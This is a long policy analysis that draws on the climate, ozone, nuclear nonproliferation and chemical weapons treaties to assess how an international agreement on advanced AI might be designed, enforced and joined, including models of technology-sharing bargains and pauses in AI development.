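For 2035, countries have promised between a quarter and a third of what their own goal requires. Even if countries kept these promises, warming would reach about 2.6°C, and under current policies it would reach 2.8°C. Last year's estimate for kept promises was 2.3–2.5°C, which is consistent with both the 0.3°C increase reported in *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (Harlan, 2026) and the 0.1°C increase reported in Naharnet's *US is a big reason for world losing ground* (2026). UNEP blames the increase on the American withdrawal.

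That withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, and the United States is due to leave the underlying 1992 convention in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). President Trump had also left the Paris Agreement in 2020, and Joe Biden rejoined within weeks of taking office. Rejoining would be harder this time, because only members of the convention can join the agreement, and lawyers disagree about whether rejoining the convention would take a new Senate vote.

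The money has also fallen short. At Copenhagen rich countries promised $100 billion a year by 2020, nearly 600 times the average annual budget of the ozone fund. The OECD counted $83.3 billion in 2020 and found that they did not meet the promise until 2022, with more than half of the money in loans. In 2024 rich countries promised $300 billion a year by 2035, after developing countries had asked for $1.3 trillion. Even in 2025, a record year, the biggest fund created for the purpose approved only $3.26 billion (Green Climate Fund, 2025). Donors paid very little to replace refrigerants in developing countries, but replacing those countries' energy systems would cost more than any donor legislature has been willing to approve.

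### Islands, oil exporters and emerging emitters

Small island states have the most to lose from warming but almost nothing to withhold in negotiations, since their emissions are negligible. In Copenhagen, Tuvalu proposed a binding treaty that would also have covered the large developing emitters, and China and India opposed it. In Paris, the islands got the 1.5°C goal into the text, along with an article on losses from climate change. Under the decision adopting the agreement, however, that article provides no basis for liability or compensation.

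Oil exporters are in the opposite position. They have a lot to lose from restraint, and the procedure protects them. In the 1990s they blocked a rule that would have allowed votes, and the talks have relied on consensus ever since, so one determined state can remove a sentence that nearly every other state wants. The latest round, in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, ended without agreement on a proposed "pact", according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

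China and India got more than either group. They could refuse limits under Kyoto because no climate treaty could succeed without them, and including them required a treaty in which every country chooses its own limit. Countries have had power in these talks when they could spoil the result, and exposed states without large emissions, oil or money have mostly had to rely on argument.

### Do weak agreements deepen?

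In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states comply with most treaties because the treaties require little more than they would have done anyway. On this view, nearly every state belongs to the Paris Agreement because it requires little of its members. The pledges support their argument, and so does the American exit, which carried no penalty under the agreement. The free-riding model explains the wide membership in the same way.

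Others think that states learn to cooperate by starting small and then raising their ambitions. A draft decision from Antalya, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), says that expected warming has fallen from more than 4°C, on some projections made before Paris, to about 2.6°C, and that 167 parties have new pledges. Governments were describing their own success, and the starting figure comes from the pessimistic end of the projections. Part of the fall is due to cheap solar and wind power, which have spread faster than even optimistic forecasters expected. But UNEP finds evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions, and government subsidies helped to make solar power cheap.

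The agreement has also survived the departure of the United States, its richest member. *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* (Gelles and Friedman, 2026) reports that 197 nations were represented in Antalya, although the United States stayed away for the second year running. The other members have not made up for the missing American cuts but have carried on much as before, roughly as the standard model assumes.

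The ozone treaties are the most popular example of agreements whose commitments become stricter over time. A 1985 convention set no limits. Two years later the Montreal Protocol required states to halve CFCs. Members agreed in London in 1990 to phase them out completely by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries brought their own deadline forward to 1996. In 2016 members extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs but are powerful greenhouse gases. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

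The Montreal Protocol, however, began with real cuts by the states that mattered most and added most of the others later. Each tightening followed worse news about the atmosphere or cheaper substitutes. The political scientist Michael Gilligan showed in 2004 that states need not choose between a wide agreement and a deep one if members can have different obligations. The protocol's ten-year delay for developing countries was such an arrangement. The Paris Agreement also allows different obligations, but it lets each state choose its own. The record suggests that a weak agreement deepens when restraint gets cheaper or the harm gets clearer, and that five-yearly meetings do little without one or the other.

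### How much of ozone carries over to AI

AI resembles ozone most in its small number of producers. Drafters could copy Montreal's threshold and make entry into force depend on the ratifying states' share of world compute. Montreal's two-thirds would not work, because the United States could meet it alone. If the United States has 75% of compute and China 15%, any threshold above 85% would require both to ratify. If China has only 10%, the threshold would have to be above 90%. Estimates of China's share are too poor to settle which threshold a treaty should use.

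Members would also have trade leverage, which in theory is stronger than it was for ozone because a few countries control the supply of advanced chips. Members could refuse chips to any state that stayed out. That would worry Brazil or Malaysia much more than China, because the United States already restricts the chips that Chinese companies can buy. A threat works only if joining removes it, so this one would move China only if the United States promised to relax those controls.

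Substitutes for advanced AI are harder to find than substitutes for CFCs were. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for a moratorium on the most advanced AI outside a single international laboratory, cites the move from CFCs to HFCs as a precedent. HFCs cooled food as well as CFCs did. A specialised medical model might similarly give a hospital most of what it wants from a frontier system, but it would not meet a military's needs. The nearest equivalent to HFCs would be a way of making powerful systems safe with little loss of capability. A company that had such a method might lobby for a worldwide rule, as DuPont did.

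The ozone process started because a leading state gained by acting alone, and no leading state is in that position on AI. In the RAND model of the AI race, a country that stops while its rival continues falls behind without removing any of the danger. No government has an estimate for AI like the EPA's for ozone. Skin cancer was a familiar disease whose deaths could be counted, and the public could picture the hole over Antarctica.

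Violations of the ozone treaty also leave evidence in the air. Scientists have found more HFC-23, a by-product of chemical manufacturing, than countries' reports account for, and the treaty's members discussed the discrepancy in November 2026. Foreign laboratories could not detect a secret AI training run by sampling the air.

Ozone restraint became cheaper each year as substitutes improved, but a pause on frontier AI may become harder to sustain over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which compute keeps growing, so a secret project needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier and the other side has less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation can last 18.9 months. Safety research that both countries carry out and can verify extends that to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. These figures depend on the example's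 assumptions, but the parties to such a pause would not have time to strengthen it gradually, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did.

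## Nonproliferation: a few states keep the weapon and reward others for forgoing it

Some governments want nuclear weapons, whereas damage to the ozone layer and the climate is a side effect of other things states want. That makes the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) a closer precedent for AI than either environmental treaty. The NPT's text also set unequal terms, allowing the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) to keep their weapons and requiring every other member to renounce them.

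In 1963 President Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states. Today there are nine, although more than 30 states have explored getting nuclear weapons, according to *Durable institution under fire*, an analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center. Scholars disagree about how much of that restraint the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty produced.

### What each side promised

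The superpowers negotiated the core of the NPT between themselves. By the end of 1966 they had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons to states that lacked them, according to *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI. Many of those states objected to a permanent division between haves and have-nots. *The Nuclear Club*, a history of the NPT, reports that Mexico's Alfonso García Robles told the UN that Latin America's own nuclear treaty, which had no privileged members, was "far superior".

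The superpowers began revising the draft in the second half of 1967. Under Article III, inspections must not hamper a member's economic or technological development. Article IV commits all members to share equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Article VI commits them to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, but sets no deadline. The final treaty was to last 25 years unless its members extended it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

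The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out the inspections. Its staff measure uranium and plutonium at declared sites and check the totals against each government's accounts. The agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where each of the five recognised nuclear powers has a veto.

The treaty needed ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states, so it could enter into force in 1970 without France and China, which joined in 1992.

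Some historians doubt that states without nuclear weapons received much for promising to forgo them. Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues (2015), in *Forum, No. 8*, discuss research by Dane Swango, who argues that Article IV was hardly a concession because the United States continued its existing policy on nuclear assistance. Stafford and Trager reply that Article IV was essential to winning support for the treaty from states that had to give something up. Both can be right, since the best side payment requires little of the giver and still persuades the recipient to join.

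### Guarantees, threats and exclusion

All non-nuclear members signed the same text, but some were much more reluctant than others. *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier 2008) explains how the superpowers dealt with this difference. A single treaty takes less effort to negotiate than separate deals, but it has to offer every member what the most reluctant one needs, while separate deals can offer the others less.

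Suppose ten states would need payments of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 to give up nuclear weapons. Each negotiation costs the sponsors 2.5, and each state's restraint is worth 10 to them. The three most reluctant states would cost more to recruit than their restraint is worth, so the sponsors leave them out. The table shows what it costs to recruit the other seven.

| Method | Payments | Negotiation | Total |
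|---|---|---|---|
| One treaty for all seven | 49 | 2.5 | 51.5 |
| Seven separate deals | 28 | 17.5 | 45.5 |
| A treaty for the three most willing, separate deals for the other four | 31 | 12.5 | 43.5 |

In Verdier's model, the sponsors spend least when they reward states that forgo the weapon and penalise those they leave out. The penalties make staying out less attractive to other states.

The history roughly fits this pattern. Bolivia and Senegal had no nuclear ambitions and ratified quickly. Sweden could have built a bomb, but its prime minister told the Americans in 1963 that the decision would depend on whether West Germany got one. The treaty gave Sweden what it most wanted, a West Germany without the bomb.

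When South Korea tried to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium, the United States threatened to cut off fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction and promised to keep American troops in the country. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory after the United States mediated and provided financial help.

Verdier tested the argument on 157 countries, 151 of which ratified, by estimating how each country's circumstances affected its chance of ratifying in a given year. A defence guarantee from a superpower raised the rate of ratification by 71%, and a long-running rivalry with another state lowered it by 41%. Larger and richer countries, which could more easily afford a bomb, also took longer to ratify.

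The figure of 71% does not show that guarantees persuaded states to sign the treaty. Many of the guarantees came through NATO, which predates the treaty by two decades, so they can't have been rewards for joining it. Latin America is an exception that Verdier cannot explain. Members of the Rio Pact, which also promised American protection, ratified about a quarter more slowly than countries with no guarantee at all.

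Exporters could also withhold nuclear technology. After India tested a device in 1974, the main suppliers formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on a list of goods to control. They soon disagreed because France, West Germany and others wanted to sell plants for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium, and the group did not meet for thirteen years. From 1977 to 1991, countries ratified the treaty at about half the rate of other years. Verdier attributes the recovery in ratifications to renewed cooperation among suppliers, but the Cold War ended at the same time, and his method cannot separate the two effects.

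### Why two enemies worked together

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the United States and the Soviet Union, which competed over almost everything else, cooperated on nonproliferation because nuclear weapons made allies harder to control. France had built a bomb and then defied the United States within NATO, while China had built one and broken with Moscow. Each superpower wanted to restrain its own allies, but not while the other's allies armed.

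On this account, the superpowers had the resources to coerce only a few states, so the regime needed most countries to comply willingly. Those countries would renounce nuclear weapons only if they expected someone to stop their neighbours from building them.

Leopoldo Nuti, reviewing in Maddux's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), thinks Coe and Vaynman give proliferation too much weight. He argues that the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike the United States forced both countries to stabilise Europe, and that Moscow worried mostly about West Germany. His account sets a stricter condition for forecasting cooperation against third countries than theirs does, because the two leading states must first reach something close to parity with each other.

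### How much the treaty itself achieved

States with no interest in nuclear weapons had little reason to stay out of the treaty, so a simple comparison of members with non-members is misleading. Suppose 40 of 200 states want a bomb, and half of those try to build one whether or not they have joined. If 150 of the 160 uninterested states join, but only 10 of the 40 interested ones do, about 3% of members and 37.5% of non-members will try to build a bomb. Members are then one-twelfth as likely to try, although the treaty in this example has no effect.

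Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016 with a statistical method that accounts for which states choose to join the NPT. They still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This correction depends on how accurately researchers can measure what governments privately wanted, and few governments recorded that for them. Fuhrmann and Lupu also tabulated 13 quantitative studies of the question, and the results vary so much that CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* asks whether statistics can settle it.

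Comparing members with outsiders can also understate the treaty's effect, because the treaty may have made outsiders less likely to build weapons too. The superpowers put pressure on both groups, and the treaty could reassure a state whether or not it had joined. Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that the regime reduced proliferation substantially, which earlier studies had not found.

Simpler evidence in the treaty's favour is that no country has succeeded in building a nuclear weapon while subject to the NPT and its inspections, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* Iraq came close to doing so. After Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, Iraq started a secret programme that employed seven thousand people. Western inspectors missed it for nearly a decade, until Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War exposed it.

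### Holdouts, defectors and the 2026 conference

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nonproliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. The superpowers did not punish them consistently. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States needed friends in the region. Verdier reports that President Carter exempted India from sanctions and that American military aid to Pakistan continued until 1990. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group let India buy civilian nuclear technology without joining the treaty. A large enough country could therefore keep its weapons and still get much of the reward for giving them up.

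When the United States failed to stop Israel, Pakistan and South Africa from building nuclear weapons, it still pressed them to hide the weapons and not to test them, according to research by Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller. South Africa later dismantled its arsenal and joined the Nonproliferation Treaty in 1991.

North Korea, the only state to have left the Nonproliferation Treaty, joined in 1985, cheated, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Members may withdraw on three months' notice if they decide that extraordinary events have put their supreme interests at risk, so the treaty offers little protection against a government that has already prepared to build a weapon.

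Iran has stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It ran a secret nuclear programme until opponents of the government exposed it in the early 2000s, and the Security Council later imposed sanctions. Under a 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits and closer inspections in exchange for sanctions relief, but the United States withdrew in 2018. The United States and Israel have since attacked Iranian nuclear sites that were under IAEA safeguards.

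Those attacks dominated the treaty's review conference, held roughly every five years, when 130 states met in New York in April and May 2026. Iran wanted the final document to condemn the attacks, while the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. The conference works by consensus, and its president, Do Hung Viet, gave up without putting the text forward, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

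The 2026 review conference was the third in a row to fail. The United States had blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East, and Russia had objected in 2022 to references to a Ukrainian nuclear plant that it occupied. Viet called the latest failure "disastrous for this regime". But Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that each conference deadlocked over a single regional issue, and states at the 2026 conference still expressed general support for the treaty. A failed review conference is therefore weak evidence that a treaty is about to collapse, but better evidence that its members cannot update it. An AI agreement would need updating far more often than the NPT.

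### Copying the bargain for AI

Scholars and technology executives, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, have suggested the IAEA as a model for governing AI (Wasil 2024, *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*). Some proposals would have an agency track advanced chips much as the IAEA tracks uranium. Stafford and Trager asked under what conditions leaders in AI could trade technology for others' restraint without anyone to enforce the deal.

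In the model, two states pursue a breakthrough called transformative AI, and one starts ahead. In each period, a state that pays for research may make a discovery or cause an accident that harms both. Any discovery might be the breakthrough, after which the winner benefits and the loser suffers permanently. Under the proposed bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something, it hands over an older discovery, so its lead stays the same size. If either breaks the deal, both stop cooperating for good.

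Whether the bargain holds depends on the size of the lead. In one worked example, a state that does research has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. The bargain holds only when the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the laggard would rather race because it might overtake. With a lead of three or more, the leader expects to win anyway and keeps its discoveries to itself. When Stafford and Trager lowered the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the bargain failed at every lead because the leader had too little to fear from a race.

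Sharing technology can sustain a deal that cash payments cannot. If the leader paid the laggard cash to do no research, the lead would grow by one discovery every two and a half periods on average. The leader could stop paying once the laggard had no hope of catching up, and a laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to honour the deal.

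The bargain can survive even if the laggard could do research in secret, for example when the breakthrough is likely to be far off or accidents would do great harm. A government that expects the breakthrough within a few years would find cheating more tempting.

Even a successful bargain restrains only the laggard. The leader continues towards the breakthrough with one fewer competitor, which reduces accidents and the pressure to rush but not the danger of the breakthrough itself. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that their model counts only the two participants' welfare, and that a total ban on the most dangerous technologies might be better for humanity.

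### Sharing AI without sharing the dangerous part

The NPT's sponsors never fully solved this problem. India made its 1974 device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. A state that enriches uranium to 4.5%, a typical level for power stations, has already done about three-quarters of the work needed to reach 90%, the usual level for weapons. Stafford and Trager cite studies finding that states that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons. They also cite Rebecca Davis Gibbons, who found that the prospect of such help persuaded some states to join the treaty.

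Nuclear inspectors can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, but no comparable measurement shows whether an AI model that helps a laboratory design vaccines would also help someone design a pathogen.

The leader could instead keep the model on its own computers and let others use it over the internet. Stafford and Trager mention this option only in a footnote, but it poses a serious problem for their proposal. Remote access is safer because the leader can monitor how others use the model and cut them off. But users learn little about how to build one, so the laggard would fall further behind, as it would if the leader paid in cash, and eventually the leader could withdraw access without restarting the race. Handing over weights or training methods would preserve the laggard's bargaining power, but it would also spread the capability the agreement is supposed to contain.

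Safety methods are easier to share. The IAEA helps countries prevent reactor accidents and protect nuclear fuel from theft, which also benefits their neighbours. An AI agency could give similar help with testing and security. But governments that want better hospitals or faster growth would probably consider safety advice a small reward.

AI models also lose value much faster than nuclear reactors, which run for decades. AI prices have been falling so fast that a member could soon buy cheaply what the leader had offered as a privilege. To keep members in, the leader would have to keep supplying newer models, which it has the most reason to withhold.

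### Who would accept second place

Verdier's theory suggests that most governments could be persuaded to sign an AI agreement. Nearly all have too little compute to build a frontier model, so they would lose little by giving up the option, and modest access to such models might be enough to persuade them. Their signatures would not restrain much AI development, though, just as Bolivia's signing of the Nonproliferation Treaty did little to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

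Countries such as France, Japan and South Korea would need separate deals. A nuclear guarantee worked well for American allies because an ally that trusted it needed its own bomb much less. A promise of protection against AI-enabled attacks would not replace a domestic AI industry, which a government also wants for jobs, tax revenue and control over its own data. The states offering protection would also have to guarantee access to AI, and the recipients would have to believe them. Ukraine gave up its Soviet warheads in 1994 after Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders, and Russia invaded twenty years later.

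The drafters of an AI treaty would also have to decide which states belong in the upper tier. A nuclear explosion is easy to define, and the NPT's drafters could put the cut-off date in the past. An AI treaty would have to use a threshold for compute or capability, both of which change every few months. States just below the threshold would have a reason to hurry to cross it before the treaty took effect.

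The excluded states would want some promise that the arrangement was temporary. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) argues that the nuclear powers can keep nearly 200 states committed to the nuclear order only by showing that they respect the demand for equity and are willing to eliminate their weapons. Leading AI states could promise to place their most powerful systems under international control one day. Other governments could reasonably ask for a date, because Article VI of the Nonproliferation Treaty has required negotiations toward nuclear disarmament for more than fifty years without setting a deadline.

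### Whether Washington and Beijing would have to agree first

The nuclear record suggests that a two-tier agreement requires its leading powers to cooperate, but not to limit their own weapons first. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the core of the NPT by 1966 but did not cap their own missiles until 1972. Washington and Beijing could similarly agree to keep the most capable AI systems out of other hands without trusting each other to stop racing.

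A nonproliferation deal would achieve much less for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. Dozens of countries could have built a bomb, so restraining them mattered. But countries other than the United States and China together own only a small share of the world's AI compute, and none is close to either leader.

American policy also makes China an unlikely co-sponsor. By restricting chip sales to Chinese companies, the United States treats China much as Verdier's sponsors treat states that would demand too much in return for joining. In Stafford and Trager's model, China would instead be the laggard that accepts technology and gives up the race. China would fit that role poorly because it has the money and engineers to continue alone. If the American lead grew, Washington would also have less reason to offer China anything.

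Without Chinese cooperation, the United States could still offer access to countries that accepted its rules, but China could offer access without those rules. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, finds that when suppliers do not form a cartel, more of them enter the market and competition grows. AI suppliers could quarrel as nuclear exporters did after 1977. Bell and colleagues (2023) argue that American leverage over potential nuclear states is already declining, so Washington will have to offer more for each deal. The United States has more leverage over AI while its companies dominate the supply of chips, which is a reason for it to negotiate early.

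An AI agency would have the same enforcement problem as the IAEA, which can inspect and report but cannot punish. Wasil concludes from the Iranian case that enforcement depends on the great powers and can change with a single election. If the agency reported violations to the Security Council, the United States and China could each veto any penalty against themselves. Wasil therefore thinks an agreement should aim to gain time for safety research, perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years, rather than delay advanced AI forever.

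The Soviet Union and the United States had also seen what atomic bombs did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and both had watched a nuclear-armed ally become harder to control. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in Maddux's forum, asks whether China would share the Soviet interest in working with Washington on nuclear weapons. Neither Washington nor Beijing has yet had to deal with a smaller ally that used its own frontier AI system to defy it.

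## The chemical weapons ban: equal rules and penalties for staying out

The nuclear treaty let five states keep the weapon that every other member renounced, but the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 applies the same rules to all its members. Each must destroy its chemical weapons and the factories that made them, and must admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's agency in The Hague.

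The states that accepted these equal rules had very unequal stakes. Members eventually declared roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent, of which Russia held about 40,000 and the United States nearly 28,000. Their combined 94% share made chemical weapons at least as concentrated as AI compute is now. All but four UN members have since joined the ban, and its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by July 2023, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023).

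### From the Geneva talks to signature

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of poison gas in war but not its manufacture, and many governments reserved the right to use it in retaliation. Walker (2022), who worked on arms control at the British Foreign Office, writes in *The Chemical Weapons Convention was a long time in the making* that work on a full ban took some twenty years.

In April 1984 Vice President George Bush presented an American draft treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The Soviet Union dismissed it at once, but negotiators kept revising a text based on it, according to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists. By then Iraq was using gas against Iran, which gave the talks some urgency.

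The two main owners then negotiated directly, agreeing in September 1989 to exchange data on their stocks and try out inspections, according to the Russian think tank PIR Center. In June 1990 President Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to stop production and cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each. That accord never entered into force, but it committed the owners of nearly all the world's chemical weapons to cuts of more than 80% before other states had to promise anything.

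The United States still wanted to keep 2% of its stocks until every state able to make chemical weapons had joined. Other delegations thought this would repeat the unequal terms of the nuclear treaty. Bush dropped the demand in May 1991, shortly after American forces had defeated Iraq, which had chemical weapons, without using any themselves. Walker credits the end of the Cold War with making agreement easier.

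Chemical companies could have wrecked the treaty, because inspectors would visit their plants. Instead, industry representatives from many countries backed a ban at a conference in Canberra in 1989. The weapons belonged to armies, so companies would lose very little if they were banned. By contrast, the United States rejected an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention partly over fears for biotechnology companies' proprietary information, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024).

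### Inspections that industry and armies could accept

The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents, mustard gas and other chemicals with little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, in large quantities.

Routine inspections of ordinary chemical plants are light. Under the treaty text published by the OPCW, inspectors give a Schedule 3 plant five days' notice and normally stay no more than a day. Each country's Schedule 3 plants and unlisted chemical plants together can receive no more than three inspections a year plus 5% of the declared sites, or 20 a year, whichever is lower. A country with 100 such sites can receive at most eight a year. According to the Congressional Record (1997), the treaty covers some 2,000 American facilities. If most were of these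 kinds, the limit of 20 a year would mean a visit to each about once a century.

Negotiators wanted a stronger tool for suspected cheating, called the challenge inspection. The Americans had asked for inspections anywhere at short notice, and Gorbachev's government accepted them in 1987. American officials then worried about foreign inspectors entering secret American sites, and by 1991 the United States was asking for a weaker version.

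The compromise kept the right to inspect but limited what inspectors see. Any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member state, whose government may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team lands. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote against it within 12 hours, so it proceeds if 11 decline to. But the accused government can cover equipment and negotiate which rooms inspectors enter, and it has up to 108 hours after they arrive to let them inside the site. That is enough time to empty a small laboratory but hardly enough to remove every trace from a factory.

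No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. The right to request one may have deterred some cheating, but governments also had reason to avoid using it, since an inspection that found nothing would have cleared the accused state and embarrassed the government that asked for it.

### What a state loses by staying out

Like the Montreal Protocol, which bans trade in CFCs with non-members, the convention penalizes states that stay out. It also gives members benefits that non-members cannot claim.

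| | Member | Non-member |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 chemicals | Can trade with other members | No trade with members since April 2000 |
| Schedule 3 chemicals | Can trade with other members | Can buy from members only with a certificate of peaceful use |
| Attack or threat of attack with gas | Can request help, and the OPCW must start investigating within 24 hours | No right to help |
| Running the treaty | A vote, turns on the council, and its nationals can be inspectors | None of these |

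The promise of help requires less of members than it seems to, because they can meet it by paying into a fund, signing an agreement to supply aid, or merely declaring what kind of help they might give.

The treaty was to enter into force 180 days after any 65 states had ratified it. Unlike the later test-ban treaty, it gave no single state a veto over its start. On 31 October 1996 Hungary became the 65th state to ratify, which set the date at 29 April 1997. The United States and Russia, which owned 94% of the declared weapons, had not yet ratified when Hungary did, so the treaty could have started without them. The drafters gambled that the largest owners would not want to be left out.

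The penalties for staying out worked. The treaty had 87 members by the date it took effect, according to ADST, an American association that records diplomats' memories. The United States and China ratified on 25 April, four days before that deadline, and Russia followed in November.

### Trade and the Senate vote of April 1997

The Clinton administration needed 67 votes in the 100-member Senate, which Republicans controlled. Supporters told senators that the chief executives of 53 chemical companies had warned that staying out could jeopardise their industry's standing as the world's preferred supplier. The industry exported $60 billion a year, and supporters put the likely loss at $600 million a year. In remarks collected by the Acronym Institute, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright also cited the $600 million figure and said the United States would have no inspectors and no seat on the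 governing body if it stayed out.

Opponents had a number too. One senator told the chamber that the treaty would directly cost American industry over $200 million a year, as the Congressional Record shows. Together the two estimates give a rough test of when the trade penalty works. Suppose $600 million is all the trade at stake and s is the share of it with countries that have joined. Staying out loses 600s. Joining loses trade with the countries still outside, 600(1 − s), and costs another 200 in compliance. Joining is better when

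600s > 600(1 − s) + 200

which means that s must be above two-thirds. Most of Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Mexico had already ratified, so the condition was probably met. Had the first 65 members all been small economies, the same penalty would have given the United States a reason to stay out.

This arithmetic exaggerates the immediate threat, since the ban on Schedule 2 trade was not due to start for three years. The $600 million was also only 1% of chemical exports. But the companies that stood to lose that money were organised and had influence with Republicans, while no company relied on nerve gas for income.

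Opponents also argued that the treaty was largely unverifiable and that its assistance article would give Iran details of American defences. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Spring, 1997), written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, called the deadline artificial. The date was real, but the United States could have joined later, as Russia did.

The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April by 74 votes to 26. It would have failed with eight fewer votes in favor. It is unclear how many senators voted for it because of trade, since supporters also argued that the treaty would provide intelligence and strengthen the stigma against gas. The deadline at least forced a vote on a treaty that had been waiting since 1993.

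### Poorer states, Arab states and the four outside

Many developing countries wanted free trade in chemicals as part of the bargain. They resented the Australia Group, an informal club of mostly rich exporters that had restricted sales of weapons ingredients since 1985. In response, Article XI of the convention bars members from restricting trade with each other in ways incompatible with the treaty. In August 1992 the Australia Group's members also promised to review their controls on states that complied.

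The export controls remained. One of the Senate's conditions required the president to certify that nothing in the treaty obliged the United States to weaken them, and the Acronym Institute reproduces the certificate. Developing countries therefore joined for a benefit that the largest exporter had said it would not fully provide. Most had no chemical weapons and gave up little by joining, which is probably why so few stayed out over this. Governments that expect access to AI in return for joining an agreement have seen this happen, and they may ask for the access first.

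At a 1989 conference in Paris, Arab governments argued that they should not have to renounce chemical weapons while Israel kept its nuclear ones. Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Libya and Syria had still not signed the treaty when the U.S. Senate was considering it, according to Environment Hawaii's *U.S. Senate Has Not Yet Ratified International Chemical Weapons Treaty*. Banning one weapon for everyone can leave countries more unequal overall if some of them have a better weapon that the ban doesn't cover.

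The Arab states' common front did not last. Many of them signed in 1993, and Jordan joined in 1997. Libya joined in 2004 as part of a deal that ended its isolation, Iraq in 2009 after an American invasion removed its government, and Syria in 2013 under threat of air strikes. Egypt still refuses to join. Israel has signed but not ratified, and North Korea and South Sudan have not joined either.

Israel has a large chemical industry and has been subject to the Schedule 2 trade ban since 2000, yet it has not joined the treaty. Trade penalties of this size have therefore not persuaded a state that sees its security at stake. Pressure on individual governments did more than the treaty's terms to get the last Arab states to join.

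### Syria and the nerve-agent attacks

In August 2013 an attack on Eastern Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people, by American estimates. Under Russian and American pressure, Bashar al-Assad's government then joined the convention to avert air strikes, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials*. Syria declared 26 sites and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The OPCW came to suspect that there were about 100 more sites.

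Syrian forces kept using gas. Investigators found that they had used sarin and dropped barrel bombs of chlorine in attacks that killed or injured thousands, which Syria and Russia denied (L'Orient Today, *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*). Chlorine is on none of the treaty's three schedules because industry uses so much of it. It still counts as a chemical weapon when someone uses it to hurt people, because the treaty bans toxic chemicals according to their intended use. Walker regards that definition as one of the negotiators' main achievements.

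Russia protected its ally Syria by vetoing Security Council action. It had no veto at the OPCW, where members can decide by a two-thirds majority when consensus fails. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation name the perpetrators of attacks in Syria, and in April 2021 they voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights. According to Newsday, no member had received that sanction before. Losing its vote mattered little to a government fighting for survival. Acting outside the treaty, the United States also struck Syrian targets, alone in 2017 and with Britain and France in 2018.

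Inspectors made real progress only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The OPCW decision *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025) refers to more than 11 years of obstruction by his regime. In May 2026 the organisation announced that it had found dozens of hidden chemical bombs and rockets, and in August it verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first destroyed in Syria since 2014. Members restored the country's rights by consensus in July (Taha, 2026, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*). Everyone knew within a few years that Syria was cheating, but it took almost 13 years to find the weapons.

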